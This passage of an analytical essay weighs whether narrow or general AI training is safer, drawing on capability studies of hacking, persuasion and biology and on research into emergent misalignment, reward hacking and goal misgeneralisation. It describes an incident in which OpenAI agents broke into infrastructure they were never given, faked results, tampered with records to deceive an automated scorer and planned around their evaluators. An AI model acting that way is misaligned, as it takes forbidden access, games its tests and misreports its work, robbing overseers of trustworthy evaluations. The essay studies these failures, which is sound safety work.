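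This evidence has important gaps. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They acknowledge that these agents made mistakes and could have misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say they knew of no important omissions beyond those they noted. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone.

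### Would ordinary controls have been enough?

The attack is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because nobody gave the agents the access they used. A company can be careful about what access it gives an AI system and still lose control if the system can take more.

However, OpenAI found that ordinary controls, namely the software and instructions it uses in its products, could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. These were preliminary experiments by the company responsible. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, even rare behaviour is likely to occur somewhere, but a reduction of that size would still make an incident like this much less likely.

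By 25 July OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the research model, which Cotra's imaginary company wouldn't have done. Its longer-term plans include using RL to discourage the kinds of behaviour it had found. Cotra's warning about patience applies to that plan, because if models only learn from the penalties to avoid detection, the problem will look smaller without being solved.

The models' written reasoning offers some protection. The agents wrote very openly there about trying to deceive the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on this reasoning so that models have less incentive to disguise it. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but this monitoring is useful only as long as models keep writing down what they are doing.

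### Awareness of being tested

The agents knew they were taking a test. They discussed a research paper about ExploitGym, tried to work out which records the scorer would read, and planned their actions accordingly. That is far more situational awareness than Cotra saw in the models of 2022.

A model can evidently plan around its evaluators while misunderstanding how they work. These models spent days trying to defeat a check that they were wrong about. They took great care over the record of their actions but seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why.

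These agents behaved worse because they recognised a test and were trying to pass it. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test and then misbehave in use. Awareness of being tested can therefore distort results in either direction, and a model that cheats on an exam might cause no trouble in a job without a score.

Adding more tests won't necessarily fix this. If developers set traps that look like chances to misbehave, Cotra expects a capable model to learn to estimate whether each chance is a trap, which amounts to estimating p in the earlier calculation. Uncertainty would discourage some bad behaviour, but only where the model couldn't tell traps from real opportunities.

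In the strongest version of her theory, a model behaves well in front of people while waiting for a chance to take control. Nothing like that turned up in this incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' stated reason for tampering with records was always to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, all of them small trials of the technique. The technique could also mislead a person reading the records, whatever the agent's reason for using it.

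### How would a narrowly trained agent behave?

The incident can't show whether general training was to blame, because both models involved were broadly trained and nobody has run an equally capable but narrowly trained agent through the same test. The difference in how many agents ran on each model is hard to interpret without knowing how many OpenAI had started on each.

An agent trained only to attack software might well have cheated too. It could have faced the same impossible tasks, been rewarded for the same shortcuts and had as much time to look for others. But broad knowledge probably helped these agents organise. They used a research paper to guess how OpenAI would score them and divided the work into teams with owners, deadlines and vetoes. A model trained only on code and security material would have had fewer examples of how people run a large project.

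Researchers could test this by training two models to the same level of skill at finding software flaws, one on broad data and the other only on code and security material. Both would then get the same reinforcement learning, including the same share of impossible tasks. If both cheated equally often, the rewards and tasks would be the main problem, and restricting the subjects a model learns would help little. If the broad model cheated or conspired more, the case for narrower training would be much stronger.

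Matching the two models' skill would be hard, because the narrow model might never become as good as the other. An easier version would start with two copies of one broadly pretrained model and train one with RL on many kinds of task and the other with RL on a single kind. If Cotra's argument about variety is right, the first copy would reason more about how to earn reward. This would test the effect of broad RL but not of broad pretraining, since both copies would already know a lot about people, computers and AI.

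## Which dangerous capabilities come with general training?

A model with no goals of its own can still do damage if a user exploits its dangerous skills. Narrower training would reduce that danger only where the skills depend on broad training. Hacking ability seems to come mostly with skill at writing code, and persuasiveness with general knowledge and fluent writing, so a developer would struggle to build a useful general assistant without either ability. Biological knowledge looks easier to leave out, but a model trained only on biology or chemistry can be dangerous too.

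How a model learned a skill also matters, because a model may learn hacking from other training even if the company stops teaching it directly.

### Hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a general-purpose model, but gave access only to selected partners because it was so good at breaking into software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and attribute the skill to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

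The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could find flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning.

One of the model's discoveries shows why programming skill might be enough to find security flaws. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had contained a flaw for 27 years in the code that tracks which pieces of a message have arrived. The code checked where a reported range ended but not where it began. Because its counters wrap around like an odometer, one number could pass two tests that no number should pass together, and the machine would crash. To find this, the model had to read code,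 work out what each value could become and test its suspicions, which is also how programmers debug. Carlini and colleagues say more generally that what makes the model better at repairing flaws also makes it better at exploiting them.

The set-up was ordinary too. The researchers gave a standard coding agent a program and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability in it.

Independent tests confirm the jump, but not Anthropic's explanation of it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A month later, the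 institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

Steady general progress could produce a jump like this. If each step succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of completing all 32 would be p³², which is about 3% when p is 0.90 and about 27% when p is 0.96. This formula is only a rough guide because real agents can retry a failed step. Still, it shows how an AI could become able to carry out whole attacks without new training in attacks.

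The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones. The model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. But real companies can be vulnerable too. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Did the developers train for it?

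OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) that general advances also produce jumps in specialised fields such as cybersecurity. But the three jumps it lists all came with Codex models, which it had optimised for programming, so they are better evidence that coding practice improves hacking skill than that general training does.

Less than two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presented the first model that the company had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities. Its score on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden data, rose by about ten percentage points. Other scores rose as well:

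| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 37.9% | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |

Capture-the-flag challenges involve a lot of command-line work, and the command-line score rose more than the hacking score. The direct training may have helped, but these results can't separate its effect from that of better tool use. They also can't show that coding practice alone was enough, because GPT-5.2-Codex did no better than the ordinary GPT-5.2 at hacking and only slightly better at software engineering.

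OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI believes that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI had spent at least seven months training models directly to find flaws, so Astra is weaker evidence than Mythos Preview that such capabilities are a by-product of general training.

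Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview is also open to interpretation. A developer could truthfully say that it didn't explicitly train a model to attack software even if the pretraining data included security manuals and published accounts of old attacks. Practice at finding and fixing bugs during RL might not count as explicit training either. Even so, the statement would mean that a coding model can learn to hack without hacking exercises.

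### Persuasion

Persuasion has been easier to study than hacking because researchers can run the same conversation with a model or a person and measure how much the participant's opinion changes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this with general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic.

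| Persuader | Average shift compared with control |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters, coached on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| General AI models | about 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, had time to prepare and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

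The researchers didn't train the models to persuade people. They only instructed them in a prompt to do so with information. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limited model also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

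The number of claims in a group of conversations predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. This evidence suggests that the models' advantage comes from quickly producing a lot of relevant material, which people also want from a general assistant. Persuasion is therefore a plausible by-product of general training, although many chat models also learn from people's ratings of their answers, and this training could reward answers for being convincing.

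Developers can also train for persuasion directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that larger models were more persuasive and that extra training for persuasion could substantially increase the effect. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model to predict how much each turn would change someone's belief.

These effects may matter less outside an experiment because they fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation with a chatbot doesn't give its operator lasting control over anyone, though a chatbot that people talk to every day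 could have a larger effect.

### Biology

General models learn biology from scientific writing in their pretraining data, and the leading ones have outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. People fear that these models could help someone with no training make a dangerous virus. A written test can't measure this risk well, because laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong.

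*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them the leading language models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that normally block dangerous requests.

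Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The models often gave wrong answers when a task required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any other resource, perhaps because a video can show how a skilled person works with their hands.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable advantage).

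The trial took place between June and August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. The trial is better evidence that a model can contain a lot of knowledge about a dangerous subject without being able to give users the practical skill. An expert who already has that skill might gain more from the same model than any of these novices did.

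### Danger without generality

Some dangerous systems aren't general. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described how a drug-design model could be used to design toxic molecules. Such a model searches for useful molecules and penalizes predicted toxicity. If someone changes it to reward toxicity instead, the same search looks for poisons. This search requires no information about people, computers or the model's own training.

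The example resembles the OpenBSD flaw in that a system often needs information about what causes harm in order to avoid it, and a user can use that information to cause harm. Models that design proteins or genomes raise the same problem, because understanding how biological sequences work can be useful for harm as well as for medicine.

Specialised models may also be strong where general ones are weak. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems make far fewer of the sequence-analysis errors that helped hold back their participants. A rule that allowed only single-subject models would permit these systems.

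Turning a design into a weapon still requires someone to understand the model's output, obtain materials and do the laboratory work. A specialised design model therefore helps experts most, while a general assistant can explain unfamiliar terms and suggest what to try next, which matters more to a beginner.

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an opinion piece in the AI publication Transformer, argues that people who doubt general AI will arrive soon should still worry about biological and cyber attacks. It predicts that the first large-scale harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere. The argument is persuasive for biology, but some of its other examples are general models with uneven skills, such as GPT-4o, a chatbot it cites for emotional manipulation. GPT-4o's harms show that a model can be dangerous without being good at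 everything, but they don't show that narrower training would have made it safe.

### Do dangerous skills rise with general ability?

If dangerous skills are by-products of general training, they should improve as general ability does. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared a large set of safety benchmarks with a combined score for general capability and reported a significant negative correlation for measures of weaponization risk. Since these were safety benchmarks, the correlation most likely means that more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

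That study predates the first reasoning models, but more recent figures for hacking are consistent with it. Before Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using METR's data, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. At these rates, task length grows about 5.9-fold a year for cyber tasks and 7.2-fold for software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the cyber trend, and performed so well on the longest tasks that the institute's test could barely measure their ability.

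Skill is only part of the danger, and the other parts don't follow general ability as closely:

- *PropensityBench* (2025) examined how readily models turn to dangerous actions, as opposed to how well they could carry them out. The correlation between a model's safety on this test and its general quality was only about 0.10, so quality accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in safety.
- *FUSE* (2026) measured hazardous knowledge, defence against harmful requests and the severity of harmful answers in 12 models. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.47 with severity and 0.56 with defence, but with so few models neither result is statistically secure.

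A developer might make a model refuse more often to help with an attack without making it less able to help. Anyone who got around the refusals could still use the model's full skill.

### Why the by-product claim is hard to test

A correlation between general ability and hacking ability could come from a shared cause, as could the common factor in benchmark scores. The leading companies have increased computing power, coding practice and tool use at the same time.

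Suppose that scale is the only thing connecting coding and hacking, and that the relationships are linear. The correlation between the two skills would then be

r(coding, hacking) = r(coding, scale) × r(hacking, scale).

If two skills each have a correlation of 0.9 with scale and are otherwise unrelated, they will have a correlation of 0.81 with each other, even though practising one doesn't improve the other. Researchers can correct for a shared cause like this if they can measure it, but the leading companies don't publish how much computing power or coding practice each model received.

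The evidence from Mythos Preview has the same problem. The model got better at hacking, but Anthropic also reported a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many other benchmarks. That fits the by-product claim, but it would also fit a model that had received more of every kind of training.

What narrowing would achieve also depends on which of the shared causes is responsible for hacking ability. If it is scale, a large model trained on a few subjects could be as dangerous as a general one. If it is coding practice, the developer would have to limit programming but could keep history and medicine. If it is practice using tools over many steps, a model could know a lot about software and still be a poor attacker. A general restriction on breadth is justified only if training on a variety of unrelated subjects improves hacking.

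To distinguish these explanations, a developer could train four models with the same computing power, varying only whether the training included extensive coding practice and whether it included security material. If the model with coding practice but no security material became a good hacker, that would be strong evidence for the by-product claim. If it didn't, developers could plausibly sell coding models that were poor at hacking.

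Anthropic says that while training Claude Opus 4.7, it experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber skills more than its other skills. The finished model is worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it is also less capable overall, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the attempt worked.

### Which risks would narrower training reduce?

Among dangerous capabilities, biological help is the best candidate for removal from general assistants. A company that sells a coding or legal assistant would lose little by leaving out detailed virology, if it could do so reliably. Systems for biological research can't do their job without the knowledge that makes them dangerous, so restricting who can use them would probably reduce the risk more than making them narrower.

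Narrow training would do much less to limit hacking unless it left out programming. A model that only translated documents wouldn't need to learn programming and would be a poor hacker. But a model trained only on software might well be as good at finding flaws as a general one, and programming is among the most valuable things developers sell. Removing the model's other abilities would mainly limit the parts of an attack that involve people, such as writing a convincing message to an employee.

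Restricting the subjects a model is trained on would limit what it can argue about more than how persuasively it argues. A chatbot that knew only about one election could still overwhelm a voter with claims about it. The experiment with slower and shorter replies suggests a more direct measure, which is to limit the speed and length of replies without changing training. This would only work where operators chose to do it, and a campaign that wanted a persuasive chatbot would have no reason to.

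Breadth matters most for harms that combine several skills. To rob a company, an attacker might need to find a flaw in its software, deceive an employee and move the money without attracting attention. A general agent could attempt all of this, whereas a specialist would need people or other systems to do the rest. The specialist's narrowness offers no protection if the attacker can also get a general model to coordinate several specialists, much as the co-mathematician directs other agents. So if one developer built only narrow systems, that would offer limited protection while capable general models remained available elsewhere.

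## Does narrow training make behaviour safer?

Leaving subjects out of a model's training may remove some dangerous skills, but the model won't necessarily behave better with the skills it has left. Several experiments suggest that narrow training can make behaviour worse. When researchers further trained general models on a narrow set of bad examples, the models began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Mixing in other data reduced the problem, at least on the usual tests.

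Training on an equally narrow set of good examples did no comparable harm, so the content of the examples seems to matter more than their narrowness. Nearly all of these experiments started with broadly pretrained models, so they are weak evidence about a model that never learned most subjects.

### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset. Every reply was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time.

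The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user fed up with their husband could hire a hitman. GPT-4.1, a later model, gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same training, and weaker models hardly ever did. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

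GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100. In the usual version of this test, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish doesn't count.

Three control models didn't show the same broad misconduct. The first learned from secure code written for the same requests. The second was trained to comply with harmful requests and did so, but didn't volunteer harm in ordinary conversations. The third learned from the same insecure code, but in its training examples the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues inferred that the apparent intention behind the code matters, because secretly adding a flaw to someone's program is malicious in a way that supplying one for a lesson isn't.

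Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that GPT-4.1 trained on the third control, the classroom version, did misbehave when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose.

Betley and colleagues describe the bad behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so emergent misalignment isn't evidence that narrow training produces an agent with its own plan. But a model that casually recommends murder is dangerous even if it has no plan.

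### Bad data or narrow data?

The secure-code model was trained on just as narrow a subject as the insecure-code model, and it behaved normally. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of this comparison in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuning four open models on either subtly harmful or sound answers in medicine, law and security. The harmful answers led to misalignment rates between 17% and 35%. After training on sound answers, the highest rate was 0.42%, or one answer out of 240.

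Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and tested them on 3,202 items instead of the eight questions. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained on good answers to the same prompts, which produced almost no misalignment. A law firm that fine-tunes a general model on competent legal work therefore has little reason to expect misalignment, but more reason to worry about errors in its data, since subtly wrong advice is enough to cause it. Earlier studies that Domingues and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on even harmless data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

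Adding ordinary helpful conversations to narrow bad data can make misaligned answers rare on standard questions without removing the underlying problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixes of these conversations and the insecure code. On the usual questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. But when the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mix, and 25.0% with 90%. The answers still weren't about programming, so a superficial resemblance to the training data was enough to trigger the misalignment.

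In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on a mix of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

Training on good data afterwards had a similar effect. After 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, the insecure-code model got a perfect score on the standard test but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled its coding data. Adding variety to the last stage of training reduces how often a model misbehaves, but it can leave misconduct that testers won't find unless they know what the bad data looked like.

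*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such repairs. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this apparent effect came from a difference in the length of the replies. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is real but more brittle than earlier papers implied.

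### Why would bad code affect anything else?

One explanation is that the model has already learned how malicious characters behave, and narrow training makes it act like one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a character in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into components that often match recognisable concepts. One component, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

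Wang and colleagues also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number for each answer, so it gives far less information than a written example. They suggest that the training drew on something the model had already learned.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace where it had learned this. They found similar components in their four models and looked for text that activated them. The models' developers hadn't disclosed their pretraining data, so the researchers searched a million documents from an open collection of web text instead. The search kept returning stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. Training on stories about villains may therefore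 teach a model the character without making the model act like it.

If this explanation is right, emergent misalignment depends on broad pretraining, because a model that has never read about malicious people has no malicious character to adopt. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a model that had been pretrained but not safety-trained, which also suggests that pretraining makes the effect possible.

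Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They argue that bad behaviour simply spreads to prompts that the model represents in a similar way to the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the distance

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ),

where h(x) is the list of numbers that represents prompt x inside the original model, μ is the average of those lists over the training prompts, and cos measures how closely the two point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malicious behaviour after training was −0.73. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the answer tended to be.

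The form of the data also mattered a lot. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also found that telling an ordinary model to play an evil character produced no such pattern with distance, so fine-tuning must differ in some way from playing a character. But the two explanations are at least partly compatible, because a model could learn a malicious character and use it mainly where the conversation resembles its training.

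A single evil character doesn't explain all the evidence either. Domingues and colleagues found that two models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in quite different ways, for example in how much they deceived or discriminated. They consider the cause unresolved, partly because each explanation is based on different models, data and training methods.

Developers can't easily confine bad behaviour to the subject where the model learned it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A broad model may learn to behave worse in general more easily than it learns to behave worse in one area.

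### Cheating that spreads

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many accidentally reward cheating. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to reward hack during realistic reinforcement learning on coding tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, who reviewed the results, the cheating led to wider misconduct, including in tests where the model worked as an agent.

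Anthropic then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts. This removed the misconduct from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agent tests. The training had covered too narrow a range of situations, so more variety would probably have helped.

A stranger remedy, called inoculation prompting, worked better. The researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but cheating no longer meant defying its instructions. When the researchers tested it without that message, misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. They think the model learns during pretraining to associate cheating with bad character, and that the permission breaks this association. Anthropic has begun using the method to train its Claude models.

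Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting, too, can hide misconduct. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a message saying this was the intended behaviour. When the same message appeared in later conversations, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure was 11.6% when the wrong answers in the training data came from GPT-4.1 itself, which is closer to what happens in RL. In another experiment, even a message with the opposite meaning could trigger the bad behaviour.

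These experiments used small-scale supervised training, while Anthropic used RL and let the models reason before acting. Adding written reasoning to the training data reduced the problem for one model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The method may therefore work better in Anthropic's setting than in these tests, but it may not remove the misconduct completely.

Better grading is a more direct remedy, and Wang and colleagues tested it by comparing two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family trained on the same programming tasks. The copy with a weak grader learned to cheat about 80% of the time, while the copy with a strict grader almost never cheated. Neither gave any misaligned answers on the main test, but the cheating copy was more likely to invent results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. Both copies had equally broad training, so the difference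 came from what the grader rewarded.

OpenAI saw cheating become more common during the training behind the Hugging Face attack. The o3-mini result makes it more plausible that such cheating affects behaviour beyond the tasks where it started, but doesn't show that cheating caused the attack.

### The agent that ignored the coin

Too little variety in training can also teach a system the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

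Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour the first.

Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The change to the reward was tiny. Suppose that an agent that always runs right still hits a randomly placed coin 55% of the time by accident. If 2% of levels have random coins, ignoring them costs

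0.02 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.009,

or less than 1% of the available reward, and yet this was enough to teach the agent to look for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reports that the coin didn't even need to appear everywhere. After training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level, an agent could find them anywhere.

Coins collected by accident also make the failure easy to mistake for partial success. In a later repeat, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent ran straight past coins, and its small lead might come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

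Not every kind of variety helps. The standard agent in the repeat had trained on 100,000 levels, and Langosco and colleagues also generated their levels automatically. The agents became good at running and jumping through this variety, but they didn't learn that the coin was the goal. The problem may even require such variety, because an agent that had memorised a few levels would fail in a new one.

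Langosco and colleagues trained another agent by rewarding it for opening chests with keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than just as a means of opening chests.

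These examples are the best support for the claim that breadth helps alignment. A varied training set can rule out wrong interpretations of the goal if it includes cases where the right and wrong interpretations lead to different rewards. The poisoned recipes suggest that language models face a similar ambiguity, because that data fit both "poison the fish dishes" and "be malicious when the sea comes up". Adding harmless conversations about fishing might have ruled out the second, though Dubiński and colleagues don't report trying this.

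Variety helps only if the reward is right in the added cases. Cotra argues that training on a wide range of imperfectly judged tasks would teach a capable model to work out what its judges reward. Someone also has to think of a case that separates the intended goal from the one the model might learn instead. This is easy when the intended goal is to reach a coin, but much harder when a model's goal might be either to help people or to please them.

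### Judgement instead of rules

Anthropic makes a related choice when it trains its models to behave well. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and is used in training, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. Unlike fixed rules, judgement can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations.

One argument against narrow training is that general understanding can make a model safer. Anthropic attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge of the world or the model's own situation, or a lack of the wisdom to act well on good values and knowledge. Narrower training could make the last two problems worse. For instance, a medical assistant that knew nothing about domestic abuse might give a patient's partner information that endangered the patient. Anthropic also explains its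 reasons to the model because it wants the model to apply broad principles in situations no rule anticipated.

Emergent misalignment gives this approach some indirect support. If training on 6,000 pieces of bad code can change how a model behaves towards people, then training on particular cases can affect its general character, and developers have reason to care what character the examples imply. But those examples were harmful, and narrow training on good code did no such damage, so the experiments don't show that teaching a model sensible rules would make it worse.

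The main drawback of judgement, as Anthropic acknowledges, is that people can't easily predict or check it. A tester can try thousands of ways to get a model to break a rule against helping to make a virus, and count how often it does. There is no such test for an instruction to "act wisely", and the fish recipes show how a model can behave well in every situation the testers thought of and badly in one they didn't.

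A model that relies on judgement is also open to persuasion, because a user can always offer it a new consideration to weigh. Anthropic accepts that rules make more sense when mistakes would do severe harm, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Helping with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid would meet all three conditions, so people who favour judgement and people who favour rules disagree less about the most dangerous requests than they first seem to.

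Knowing what is right may also not be enough. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and took part anyway. Those agents didn't learn from Anthropic's constitution, so their behaviour doesn't test it. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on rules and another on the reasons for them, then compare how the two behave in new situations.

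### What would a test of a narrow model look like?

All the models in these experiments except the game-playing agents had been trained on a wide range of text before researchers fine-tuned them. Even the most specialised, the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, produced misaligned answers to questions about ruling the world. It could do so only because it had learned something about people and power. Fine-tuning changes how such a model uses what it has learned, whereas a model trained narrowly from the start would never learn most of it.

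To test the second kind of narrowing, researchers could train three models from scratch to the same level of programming skill. One would learn from broad data, one from broad data without stories and discussions of malicious behaviour, and one from code and technical manuals only. They would then fine-tune one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. The code-only model couldn't sensibly answer questions about husbands or dinner parties, so the test would have to use other programming tasks and check, for example, whether the model hides errors from a reviewer or deletes backups.

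The two explanations of emergent misalignment predict different results:

| Model before fine-tuning | If malicious characters cause the spread | If similarity to the training data causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Bad behaviour appears in many subjects | Bad behaviour appears mostly in prompts like the training data |
| Broad, without material about malice | Much less spread | About the same spread |
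| Code only | Flawed code but little deliberate sabotage | Bad habits affect much of its work, because all of it resembles the training data |

None of the language-model experiments described here made this comparison. Models trained on filtered data come closer, since they never learned some of what other models learned, but most are still broad.

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on CoinRun were narrow from the start. They learned only one game and still acquired a goal that nobody intended, so a narrow system can be misaligned in this sense. Their mistake was harmless because all they could do was run to the wrong end of a level. The same kind of mistake could be serious in a narrow system that controlled a power station or chose drug doses, even if the system had no concept of a villain.

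## Can a capable model be made or kept narrow?

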